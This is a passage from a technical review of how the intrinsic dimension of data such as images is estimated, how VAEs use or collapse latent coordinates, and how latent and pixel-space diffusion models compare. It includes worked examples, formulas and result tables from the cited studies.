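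FLIPD took 0.13 seconds for a CIFAR-10-sized image, compared with 10.8 seconds for the score-rank method. It was also more accurate on many of the test datasets. On a mixture of curved manifolds with 10, 25 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, its average error was 3.9, compared with 6.8 for local PCA, 18.6 for LIDL and 74.2 for the score-rank method. But on a mixture of flat manifolds with up to 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, its error was 14.3, compared with 0.01 for local PCA.

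With fully connected networks, FLIPD gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST figure is similar to the score-rank estimates, but this is not independent confirmation, because both methods estimate the dimension from the score of a diffusion model. *FiGuRO* (2026) reports that FLIPD estimates were too high at low noise levels, and warns that a fully connected network can underfit complicated data, which also raises the estimates. The figure of 130 could therefore be too high.

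The results for images also depended on the network. When Kamkari and colleagues switched to UNets, a standard architecture for image diffusion models, they could no longer find a sensible noise level automatically and had to choose one by hand. The estimates still ranked images plausibly. Their rank correlation with PNG file size was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets, compared with at most 0.44 for two estimators based on neighbouring data points. More detailed images make larger PNG files, so the correlation shows that FLIPD tracks complexity, but not that its estimates of dimension are correct.

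Another problem is that these methods measure the surface the model has learned, which can differ from the one the data lie on. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, generated 128 pictures of hands and asked people to mark those with missing, extra or deformed fingers. The faulty hands tended to have higher estimated dimensions. Sobieski and colleagues think the model had learned directions of variation that real hands do not have, such as a varying number of fingers. The noise level strongly affected how well the estimates separated good hands from faulty ones.

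### Dimension depends on scale

Tempczyk and colleagues give the example of a particle moving along a curve, whose position we measure with some error and store with a limited number of digits. At the scale of the last digit, the data are isolated points on a grid and have dimension 0. At the scale of the measurement error, they form a two-dimensional cloud. At larger scales, only the one-dimensional path is visible.

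We can make this precise by asking how well an ideal denoiser can recover a data point. Add Gaussian noise of variance t to x, and call the result y. The best reconstruction, in the sense of having the smallest mean squared error, is the average of all the clean points that could have produced y. If x lies on a d*-dimensional surface, this average removes the noise that points off the surface but cannot remove the noise along it, so an error of about t · d* remains. Guth and colleagues therefore define the effective dimension around x as

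d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · E[ ‖x − E[x | y]‖² | x ],

where the outer average is over the noise. They prove that the same quantity is D minus the rate at which the average of −log p(y) rises with ½ log t. This is LIDL's slope, averaged over noisy copies of x instead of taken at x itself, so the denoising and density approaches measure nearly the same thing. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, likewise prove that the local intrinsic dimension is a lower bound on a diffusion model's denoising loss, and they use the loss itself as an estimate.

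For Gaussian data, we can calculate the effective dimension by hand. If a coordinate has variance λ, the best denoiser multiplies its noisy value by λ/(λ + t), and the mean squared error is λt/(λ + t). Dividing by t and adding up the coordinates gives, on average over x,

d_eff(t) = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + t).

A coordinate counts almost fully when its variance is far above t and hardly at all when its variance is far below t. Suppose three coordinates have variances 1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

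| Noise variance t | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.0001 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 0.00001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.9 |

Strictly, the data are three-dimensional because their density is positive everywhere. But a dimension of 1 or 2 is just as useful an answer to someone who doesn't care about variations below a certain size.

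The estimators behave the same way on less regular data. For points on the surface of a thin doughnut, FLIPD gave a dimension of 2 at low noise and 1 at high noise, where the doughnut looks like a circle. Too much noise can hide real variation altogether. When Tempczyk and colleagues used noise above 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST images with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, they estimated a dimension near zero for a whole cluster of images of dark clothes. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) treats all such estimates as approximations that depend on scale.

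Scale may also explain part of the disagreement about MNIST. Even neighbouring digits are quite far apart, so nearest-neighbour methods mostly detect large variations such as tilt and thickness. Diffusion-based methods use small amounts of noise and can also detect slight variations in the edge of a pen stroke. But scale cannot explain all of the disagreement, since the nearest-neighbour estimates were also far too low for the 50-dimensional sphere, where every direction varies equally.

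### Photographs in the study by Guth and colleagues

The most detailed measurements for photographs come from the density model that Guth and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. A standard diffusion model learns only the gradient of the log-density, which shows how the density changes where there are data but not how dense one cluster is relative to another across a gap. Guth and colleagues instead trained a network to output −log p(y, t), the negative log-density of an image y with noise variance t, and fitted its derivatives with respect to both y and t.

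Fitting the derivative with respect to t as well solves the problem of the gaps between clusters. Separate clusters merge as the noise grows, and tracking the density as they merge reveals its relative height in each cluster. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, which fixes the remaining constant. In a test on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, fitting both derivatives recovered the correct density, but fitting only the gradient with respect to y did not.

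They then computed the log-density of 50,000 greyscale test images. The highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000. By comparison, about two thirds of the samples from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions have densities within a factor of 10^20 of the typical value. Models that build images from independent parts predict a similarly narrow range.

The probability of finding a kind of image in a dataset is its density times the volume that such images fill. Since both low-density and high-density images turn up despite this ratio, the low-density images must fill a volume that is larger by nearly the same factor. The low-density images are full of texture, while the high-density ones show small objects on blank backgrounds. This fits the dimension estimates, because a textured image can change in many more directions and still look natural.

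The average log-density implies that natural images occupy about one part in 10^4,670 of the space of all greyscale images of this size. Yet the model's distribution has the full 4,096 dimensions, so the rarity of natural images among random ones does not by itself show that they lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

The wide spread of dimensions at a single noise level appeared at noise variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², with pixel values from 0 to 1. Some textured images had nearly 4,096 dimensions even at fairly high noise, while some blank ones stayed low-dimensional even when the noise was much smaller than the step between adjacent pixel values. At still higher noise, the effective dimension of every image fell to zero.

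Guth and colleagues mention two limits. The images have only 256 grey levels, so estimates below a noise variance of about 10⁻⁵ are weak evidence about the original scenes. The limited number of grey levels may also explain why the estimated dimension briefly dips as the noise decreases. They also trained the model only down to a variance of 10⁻⁹, so estimates below that reflect the network's built-in tendencies. The most informative variances therefore run from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², which still spans a factor of 1,000 and corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 26 grey levels.

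The high estimates are less certain than the low ones. No real network denoises perfectly, and the extra error raises the estimate, so on average the method gives an upper bound. A network that handles fine texture badly will make textured images look higher-dimensional than they are. There is also no proof that the training objective leads to a good approximation of the true density, although two models trained on separate images agreed closely.

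Guth and colleagues conclude that their results "challenge simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis". They also think the dimensions are too high to explain how networks learn image distributions from the available data, so photographs must have some other regularity as well.

### How far to trust the estimates

An estimator's result can be too high or too low. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test of TwoNN on spheres with 1 to 8 dimensions, using 500 points in a 32-dimensional space and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every coordinate. The estimates were too high by factors of about 2 to 18, and a one-dimensional circle came out at 18.7. If the circle has radius 1, neighbouring points are only about 0.013 apart along it, so the nearest-neighbour distances depended mainly on the noise. The paper treats all its dimension measurements as unreliable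 for this reason.

Even DANCo, which did well on clean data, has trouble with noise and with samples that differ in scale. With noise equal to 40% of the typical distance between neighbours, its average error over 24 manifolds was 27.7%. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 17.6% by using more distant neighbours. They also generated 70-dimensional data in which some samples had a much larger scale than others, and DANCo estimated 22.8 dimensions. Dividing each sample by its known scale raised the estimate to 71.9. Photographs vary in contrast in much the same way, so a low estimate for them could have the same cause.

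Estimators can agree and still be wrong. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to 698 images of a sculpted face, which vary in two camera angles and one lighting direction, so the expected dimension is 3. Six gave between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two gave 10.1 and 25.7. For the digit 1 in MNIST, seven gave between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7. Most of these methods rely on the distances between neighbours, so they can share a bias that makes them agree.

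Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, found a similar gap in images of radio galaxies. Their Levina–Bickel estimates ranged from about 8 to 40 for different groups of images, and their score-rank estimates were much higher. They suggest that noise in the telescope data may have raised the score-rank estimates. No one knows the true dimension, so we cannot tell from this comparison which method is closer. Realistic test images with a known dimension would help, but those of Koulakis and Seibold vary in only three or four ways, too few to check an estimate of 100.

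Biased estimators can fail even to rank datasets correctly by intrinsic dimension, as Schulte and Rügamer show using the internal representations of neural networks. Most network layers can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot increase the intrinsic dimension; for example, it cannot turn a curve into a surface. The dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but nearest-neighbour estimates rise through the early layers of image classifiers and of language models such as Llama and Mistral.

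In the language models that Schulte and Rügamer studied, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This moved the ratios between these distances closer to 1, which raised the estimated dimension. They suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, because the estimates follow a pattern very similar to that of a direct measure of this spread.

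This objection is decisive if we treat the estimates as exact dimensions, but less decisive if we treat them as dimensions at a certain scale. Suppose two independent Gaussian coordinates have variances 1 and 0.0001, and a layer multiplies the second by 100. The exact dimension is 2 before and after. At a noise variance of 0.1, however, the effective dimension doubles from 0.9 to 1.8, because the second coordinate, which varied too little to matter, now varies as much as the first. An estimate without a stated scale is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing two such estimates can be misleading.

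### Which form of the hypothesis the measurements support

None of these measurements can confirm the exact form of the manifold hypothesis, which concerns the dimension in the limit of infinitely small distances. Digital images contain no information below one grey level. At that scale, the stored images are isolated points with dimension zero, while random sensor noise would give the underlying light measurements the full dimension D. The estimators also count only directions, so a low estimate is equally compatible with a single manifold, a union of manifolds, or a shape with crossings.

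The measurements support the approximate form better, at least for simple images. The highest nonlinear estimate for MNIST, 182, is less than a quarter of the 784 pixels. The results of Guth and colleagues support the approximate form for photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds, but not for heavily textured ones. The measurements therefore don't support the claim that photographs in general lie near a surface of one fixed dimension far below D.

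Before using these estimates to choose d, a designer should decide how much error is acceptable. In the three-coordinate Gaussian example, keeping only the first coordinate gives a mean squared error of 0.0101, and keeping two reduces it to 0.0001. Whether the second coordinate is worth keeping depends on what the model is for, so a designer cannot decide this from an estimate of d*.

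## What happens in a VAE when the latent dimension is too small or too large

A VAE may leave some of its d latent coordinates unused, where d is the latent dimension the designer chose. This is easiest to see in a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder are both linear maps.

### Linear VAEs and posterior collapse

The best linear VAE is the same model as probabilistic PCA, as Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. Probabilistic PCA treats the data as Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + γI, where W is the decoder's matrix and γ is the decoder variance.

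If the data have variance λ along a principal direction and a latent coordinate maps to that direction with weight w, the model's variance there is w² + γ, where γ is the decoder variance. When λ is larger than γ, the best choice is w² = λ − γ, which matches the data's variance exactly. When λ is smaller than γ, the decoder noise alone varies more than the data, so the best choice is w = 0. The model therefore keeps only the directions in which the data's variance exceeds γ.

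Suppose the data have variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04 in four directions, and the VAE has four latent coordinates. The VAE keeps three directions if the decoder variance is 0.1 and two if it is 0.5. The encoder's variance for a kept coordinate is γ/λ, where γ is the decoder variance and λ is the data variance in that direction, so it is small when the coordinate carries precise information.

| Variance of the data | Encoder variance when γ = 0.1 | Encoder variance when γ = 0.5 |
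|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 (unused) |
| 0.04 | 1 (unused) | 1 (unused) |

Each coordinate the VAE keeps adds ½ log(λ/γ) nats to the KL term on average, while an unused coordinate adds nothing. When γ = 0.1, this is 1.84 nats for the direction with variance λ = 4 and 0.46 nats for the one with λ = 0.25.

The number of directions the VAE keeps thus depends on the decoder variance, much as the effective dimension depends on the noise variance. For these data, the effective dimension is 2.9 at a noise variance of 0.1 and 2.0 at 0.5, close to the three and two directions that the VAE keeps.

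If d = 2 and the VAE learns its decoder variance γ, it keeps the two directions with the largest variance, and γ settles at the mean of the discarded variances, (0.25 + 0.04)/2 = 0.145. The samples have the right variance in the kept directions, but a variance of 0.145 in the other two, where the true values are 0.25 and 0.04. Since 0.25 is above 0.145, the model would use a third coordinate if it had one, and γ would fall to 0.04.

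Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder gives a latent coordinate nearly a standard Gaussian for every input, though some researchers reserve the term for cases where every coordinate collapses. The KL term in the ELBO favors collapse and is usually blamed for it, but Lucas and colleagues proved that in a linear VAE the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks. If the noise level γ is fixed too high, a collapsed solution maximizes the likelihood. If the model learns γ, the collapsed solutions become unstable, because lowering the noise lets the model encode another direction.

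Deep VAEs behave similarly. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent coordinates on MNIST, fixing the decoder variance γ at different values. About 90% of the coordinates collapsed at γ = 10, 27% at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0.01. Many public implementations fix γ at 1 without comment, which in effect sets how many coordinates the model uses.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that every latent coordinate of a nonlinear VAE collapses once γ exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. When they trained a small nonlinear VAE on 8-dimensional Gaussian data, it collapsed almost exactly at the predicted value. This is a weak test because the linear theory already covers Gaussian data. Their argument also considers only small departures from the collapsed state, so it does not rule out a better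 solution further away.

### Dai and Wipf on nonlinear VAEs

Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, studied VAEs that learn their own decoder variance, with data that lie exactly on a d*-dimensional surface. They assumed that the surface can be smoothly flattened into ordinary d*-dimensional space, which rules out circles and spheres.

Call a latent coordinate active if its encoder variance goes to zero along with γ, and let a be the number of active coordinates. When γ is small, twice the VAE's loss is roughly

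C/γ + (D − a) log γ + constant,

where C is the squared reconstruction error that would remain even without encoder noise. The D log γ part comes from the decoder's density, which rises as its noise shrinks. The −a log γ part comes from the KL term. Encoder noise in an active coordinate shows up as error in the output, so its variance has to shrink in proportion to γ, and that precision costs ½ log(1/γ) nats per coordinate.

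Suppose D = 10, d* = 2 and γ = 0.0001. With two active coordinates and perfect reconstruction, the expression is 8 × (−9.21) = −73.7. A third active coordinate raises it to 7 × (−9.21) = −64.5 without improving the reconstruction. With only one active coordinate and a remaining reconstruction error of 0.01, the expression is 0.01/0.0001 + 9 × (−9.21) = 100 − 82.9 = 17.1. The expression is therefore lowest when the number of active coordinates equals d*.

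If d is at least d*, the error C can be zero, and the loss keeps falling as γ goes to zero. If d is less than d*, some error always remains because the VAE cannot encode all the variation in the data. It treats the rest as noise, and the loss is lowest near γ = C/(D − d). In the linear example, this is again 0.29/2 = 0.145.

When the latent dimension is too large, the surplus coordinates fill with noise. Their encoder variance goes to 1, and the decoder learns to ignore them. Dai and Wipf checked this in trained models by adding noise to one coordinate at a time. Noise in coordinates with an encoder variance of 1 had no effect on the image, while noise in those with a variance of 0.02 or less changed it considerably.

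However, the (D − d*) log γ term does not depend on the distribution the model has learned on the surface, so a VAE is prone to manifold overfitting. In practice, the codes of the training images do not follow the standard Gaussian from which the model samples codes to generate new images.

Dai and Wipf fix this with a second VAE. They train the first one as usual and sample a code for each training image from the encoder's distribution. They then train a small second VAE, also with d latent coordinates, on these codes. To generate an image, they sample from a standard Gaussian, pass the result through the second decoder to get a code, and pass that code through the first decoder.

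The noise in the surplus coordinates helps by spreading the codes over all d dimensions, which gives them an ordinary density. Dai and Wipf proved that in that case a VAE can reach its optimum only by learning the right distribution. A deterministic autoencoder with surplus coordinates would leave its codes on a thin set, like the ring of teapot codes.

They compared the models on four datasets with d = 64. The scores are FID, where lower is better.

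| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, γ fixed at 1 | 52.0 | 84.6 | 160.5 | 55.9 |
| VAE, γ learned | 54.5 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| VAE, γ learned, with a flow in the encoder | 54.8 | 62.1 | 81.2 | 65.7 |
| Two-stage VAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |

The second stage helped on every dataset, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. Dai and Wipf also measured how far the codes were from a standard Gaussian. CIFAR-10 had the smallest mismatch after the first stage, so the second stage had less to correct. Training both stages together did no better than the first stage alone, as we would expect from manifold overfitting.

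### What training finds

Koehler and colleagues showed that a VAE's loss can fall without limit even if the model has learned a surface with too many dimensions. In linear VAEs, gradient descent removes the extra dimensions, because any decoder output in a direction in which the data do not vary only adds error. Training shrinks that output exponentially fast, which explains why their linear VAEs always found the right subspace.

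Nonlinear VAEs have no such guarantee. Suppose that the first d* coordinates of the data are independent Gaussians, the next is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum of them, and the rest are zero. A decoder that models the sigmoid coordinate as another independent Gaussian can still reconstruct every data point perfectly. But most of its samples violate the sigmoid relationship, so the samples fill d* + 1 dimensions instead of d*.

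Koehler and colleagues trained VAEs on data of this kind and on spheres, and counted the latent coordinates with an encoder variance below 0.1. They then repeated the runs with the decoder variance prevented from falling below about 0.018. The counts are averages over runs.

| Data | d* | D | d | Active coordinates | Active coordinates with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
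| Sphere | 2 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sphere | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sphere | 4 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Sphere | 6 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 17 | 8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 22 | 16 | 6.3 | 5 |
| Sigmoid | 7 | 15 | 13 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Sigmoid | 7 | 28 | 24 | 8 | 7 |

Using three active coordinates for an ordinary sphere is not really a mistake, because a sphere does not fit into two, but five is more than it needs. The sigmoid data are more informative because they satisfy the theory's assumptions, and the VAE still used too many coordinates in most settings. The floor corrected the counts, but the samples still lay some distance from the true surface, so a correct count does not mean the model has learned the right shape.

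Zheng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, proved that the best VAE does have exactly d* active coordinates as γ goes to zero. They limit how steep the encoder and decoder can be and, like Dai and Wipf, assume a surface that flattens smoothly. Their result is consistent with that of Koehler and colleagues, who considered any solution whose loss falls without limit, however slowly. An extra active coordinate only slows the fall. At γ = 0.0001 it adds 4.6 nats to the loss, so training can easily fail to remove it while still reducing much larger errors.

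Zheng and colleagues trained VAEs with 20 latent coordinates on artificial data of 2 to 10 intrinsic dimensions. The number of active coordinates matched the intrinsic dimension in 13 of 15 settings. The two mismatches occurred with data of ten ambient dimensions, where the VAE used 7 coordinates instead of 8 and 8 instead of 10. With only five latent coordinates and data of six or more intrinsic dimensions, all five were active and the reconstruction error was several times larger.

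The number of active coordinates depended heavily on the initial decoder variance γ. For 10-dimensional data, the VAE had 10 active coordinates when log γ started at −20, 8 when it started at 0, and only 1 when it started at 20. A high initial variance reduces the penalty for reconstruction errors, so coordinates collapse early and may never recover.

Zheng and colleagues also studied conditional VAEs, which give both networks extra information about each input, such as its class label. If this information determines t of the d* directions, the best model needs only d* − t active coordinates, because the extra information doesn't add to the KL term. With d* = 10 and t = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the trained models had 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 active coordinates, as predicted.

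A conditional VAE can also use different numbers of coordinates for different inputs. Zheng and colleagues mixed data from five manifolds with 1 to 5 dimensions and gave the model a label for each point's manifold. With an ordinary decoder, the model used four active coordinates for all five manifolds. After they added an attention layer that could switch coordinates on and off, the number of active coordinates matched each manifold's dimension. A single large d can therefore work for a union of manifolds, at least when labels identify them and the decoder is flexible enough.

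### Using fewer latent coordinates than the data have dimensions

A long enough curve can pass close to every point of a square. For example, 100 parallel lines spaced 0.01 apart, joined at the ends into one zigzag, come within about 0.005 of every point in a unit square. A generator that maps one latent number to a position along this curve produces points spread almost uniformly over the square.

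Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, proved that this works in general. For any closed, bounded d*-dimensional manifold without edges, and a distribution on it whose density stays above some positive minimum, a large enough network can bring the Wasserstein distance below any ε > 0 from a latent space of any dimension, even 1. The cost is the size of the network. When d is greater than d*, a width of order

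D · ε^(−d*/α)

is enough, where α is a constant that describes how smooth the required map is. When d is at most d*, their bound becomes

D · ε^(−d/α(d, ε)),

where α(d, ε) goes to zero as ε does, because the map has to fold more and more sharply. With d = 1 and ε = 0.1, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the second factor from 100 to 10¹⁰.

These are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a network must be this large. The bound looks too high when d = d*, since small networks did well there. Wang and colleagues trained networks to minimise the Wasserstein distance directly, and needed the following sizes for a similar quality of fit.

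| Target | Hidden layers with d = d* | Hidden layers with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 layers of 10 units | 5 layers of 200 units |
| Surface of a cylinder | 3 layers of 25 units | 7 layers of 250 units |
| Solid cube | 3 layers of 128 units | 5 layers of 256 units |

The targets have only two or three dimensions, but filling a 20-dimensional cube with strands 0.1 apart would take a curve about 10¹⁹ units long. Wang and colleagues also point out that training isn't guaranteed to find such maps, especially when d is far too small.

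The trick would not reduce the information a VAE has to encode either. Recording two coordinates to a precision of 0.01 takes about 2 × 4.6 = 9.2 nats. Recording a position on the zigzag equally well requires a precision of one part in 10,000, which also takes about 9.2 nats. Neighbouring points on different strands can have very different codes, so the encoder would have to learn a map full of jumps. Zheng and colleagues exclude this case by limiting how steep the networks can be.

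### Choosing d in practice

A common way to choose the latent dimension d is to train autoencoders with several values of d and look for the point where the reconstruction error stops falling. On real data there may be no clear point where this happens. When Zheng and colleagues increased d from 16 to 32 on Fashion-MNIST, the number of active coordinates stayed at 9, but the reconstruction error still fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

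Good reconstructions do not guarantee good samples. Dai and Wipf varied the latent dimension d from 4 to 256 on Fashion-MNIST and from 8 to 512 on CelebA. Reconstructions generally improved as d grew. Once d was large enough, the VAEs' sample quality stayed about the same over a wide range of d, but the sample quality of a Wasserstein autoencoder with a deterministic encoder was much more sensitive to d.

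Another method is to train one model with a large d and count its active coordinates. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) describes a case where this worked well. Two of the ten latent coordinates controlled nearly all of the output, and they had much the same effects as the coordinates of a model trained with d = 2.

The usual rule counts a coordinate as active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the dataset. The threshold is arbitrary, but *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) found that it rarely matters. Across 180 trained models, the rule agreed on more than 99% of coordinates with an entropy-based criterion calibrated separately for each model, because active and collapsed coordinates were far apart.

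Some models lack such a clear gap. *All-Atom GPCR-Ligand Dynamics Simulation via a Residual Latent Flow Mode* (2026) reports a VAE for the movements of receptor proteins in which 92.2% of the coordinates were active at a threshold of 0.01, but only 43.5% at 0.05. A designer should look at the whole distribution of variances before trusting a count of active coordinates.

Even an unambiguous count of active coordinates depends on the trained model as well as the data. Lucas and colleagues let their MNIST VAEs learn the decoder variance from different starting values. The variance always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed coordinates ranged from 23% to 74%, leaving about 53 to 154 active coordinates for the same images and network. Zheng and colleagues, using different preprocessing, a different network and a different criterion, counted 12 or 13 on MNIST.

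*λ-VAE* (2026) traces part of this to an imbalance during training. The reconstruction term pushes the encoder's noise in each coordinate down, and the KL term pushes it back towards 1. If the reconstruction term's push is too weak, the coordinate collapses, even if the data have a direction it could have encoded. A low count of active coordinates is therefore weak evidence of a low intrinsic dimension.

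Clapham and colleagues also found that collapsed coordinates can still contain information. After rescaling the tiny variations in the encoder's means for these coordinates, they could recover class labels and other properties of the input. Anyone who uses the means as features may therefore lose information by discarding the collapsed ones. This matters less for generation, because the decoder receives these coordinates with noise far larger than the signal.

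*ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) replaces the fixed standard Gaussian prior with one that has a separate variance for each latent axis, and estimates those variances from the encoded data. The estimates show which axes are relevant, so the designer does not have to find d by trial and error. But they still describe only one trained encoder, and they may vary with the decoder variance and the course of training, as counts of active axes in an ordinary VAE do.

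A designer could instead estimate d* before training and set d accordingly, but published estimates can differ widely, as they do for MNIST. Even a perfect estimate would only be a lower limit on d, since d sometimes has to exceed d*, as with the teapot photographs.

All three methods are better at ruling out values of d that are too small than at finding the right one. In a VAE, it is usually safer to choose d too large, because missing directions turn into noise while surplus coordinates do little harm, though Dai and Wipf warn that training gets harder when d is far too large. It also helps to learn the decoder variance, start it low, and repeat training from several starting values to check whether the number of active coordinates is stable. A large d is riskier in a deterministic autoencoder, because nothing fills the surplus coordinates with noise.

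## Image generation with and without a compressed latent space

Image generators offer a practical test of whether a small latent space is necessary, because researchers have trained models with and without one on the same photographs. Latent diffusion models compress images before modelling them, while pixel-space diffusion models work directly on the pixels. The usual benchmark is ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, where D = 196,608.

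### Fréchet inception distance

Most of the evidence consists of FID scores. To compute one, researchers pass real and generated images through a classifier called Inception, record 2,048 features of each image, and fit one Gaussian to the real features and another to the generated ones. FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2)),

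where m_r and C_r are the mean and covariance of the real features, and m_g and C_g are those of the generated ones. Lower is better. If one feature, uncorrelated with the rest, had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images but 0.1 and 0.8 in the generated ones, it would add 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

Details that do not affect Inception's features do not change FID, and a model that memorised its training images could score very well. The score also depends on how researchers draw the samples. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2025) found that generating the same number of images for each class, instead of picking classes at random, lowered FID by about 0.1. Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the class label at each denoising step, changes FID much more. The latent diffusion model DiT scores 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 with it.

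### Latent diffusion and the number of channels

DiT works on the codes of SD-VAE, the autoencoder from the original latent diffusion work. SD-VAE turns a 256-by-256 image into a 32-by-32 grid with four channels. The grid holds 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image. One pass through DiT takes about 119 billion operations, compared with 1,120 billion for ADM-G, a pixel-space model from 2021 with a worse FID.

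A latent diffusion model benefits from the extra training of its autoencoder as well as from its shorter codes. This training usually includes a perceptual loss, which compares images using the features of a pretrained classifier, and an adversarial loss, which penalises copies that a second network can tell from real images.

Adding channels to the code makes the copies more accurate but can make the codes harder to generate. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) credits this observation to Yao and Wang, who in 2025 proposed training the autoencoder so that its codes resemble the features of a pretrained vision network. *KVAE* (2026) tested this directly on audio, with 16, 32, 40, 64 and 128 channels and otherwise identical training. Reconstruction kept improving up to 128 channels, but above 64 the diffusion model learned more slowly and produced worse audio after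 the same number of training steps.

*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) offers an explanation. An autoencoder can copy its inputs more accurately if it places the codes of different images far apart. But a diffusion model sometimes generates codes that lie between those of real images, and if the codes of real images are far apart, the decoder has not learned to decode the ones in between.

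The best number of channels can depend on the size of the generator. *When Worse is Better* (Ramanujan and Tirumala, 2024) found that smaller generators can benefit from stronger compression even when it makes reconstruction worse, and *KVAE* describes 64 channels as the optimum for a generator of one size, not a property of audio. Since the data's intrinsic dimension cannot depend on the size of the generator, the best number of channels does not measure it and reflects the training budget more than the data.

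### Representation autoencoders

Zheng and colleagues instead encoded images without compressing them. Their representation autoencoder (RAE) uses a pretrained vision network, usually DINOv2, as a frozen encoder and trains only a decoder. DINOv2 turns an image into 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, for a total of 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as in the image itself. The latent dimension d therefore equals D, even though the model runs diffusion on codes rather than pixels.

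At first, a standard DiT generated these codes poorly, scoring 23.08 without guidance, compared with 7.13 on SD-VAE codes. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained small diffusion models on a single image to predict the velocity, the difference between the clean data and the noise. Training succeeded only when the network's width was at least the token's dimension, and doubling the depth did not help.

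In this setting, a network of width w provably cannot bring the average loss per coordinate below (n − w)/n, where n is the number of values in a token.

| Network width w | Token size n | Lowest possible loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 768 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 384 | 1,024 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The network has to be so wide because of the noise, which has n independent values in every token. To predict the velocity, the network has to carry all of them from its input to its output. The data cannot be the reason, because the intrinsic dimension of a single image is zero.

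Zheng and colleagues therefore used a network wider than the tokens. They also trained at higher noise levels, because the same amount of noise hides less of an image when the image is spread over more coordinates. This reduced the FID from 23.08 to 4.81. Training the decoder on slightly noisy codes reduced it to 4.28, and adding a shallow but very wide final stage to the diffusion model reduced it to 2.16. After ten times as much training, the model reached an FID of 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance.

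High-dimensional codes can therefore work very well, but the type of code matters. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same diffusion model on raw pixels, cut into 256 patches of 768 numbers each, it scored 30.56 instead of 2.16. Both versions had the same latent dimension, so the difference must come from how the features represent the image.

This result counts against the rule that d must be small, but not against the images having a low intrinsic dimension. The codes are a smooth function of the image, so their intrinsic dimension cannot exceed that of the images. A small share of directions also accounted for nearly all the variance in the features that Jiang and colleagues compressed for SRC-Flow.

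Representation autoencoders have not replaced compressed codes either. *DiffusionBench* (2026) compares many autoencoders under the same short training schedule, with guidance. A conventional compressing autoencoder, FLUX.2-VAE, had the best FID, 1.37, while the better representation autoencoders scored around 1.7 to 1.9. Some newer representation autoencoders have returned to compression. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), for example, merges each window of neighbouring tokens into one.

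### Predicting the clean image

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) trained a plain transformer, JiT ("just image transformers"), on raw pixels. It has no autoencoder, perceptual loss or pretrained parts. JiT is a full-dimensional latent model, yet Li and He justify it with the manifold hypothesis.

Their argument concerns what the network should predict. During training, the network sees a mixture of a clean image x and Gaussian noise ε,

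z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

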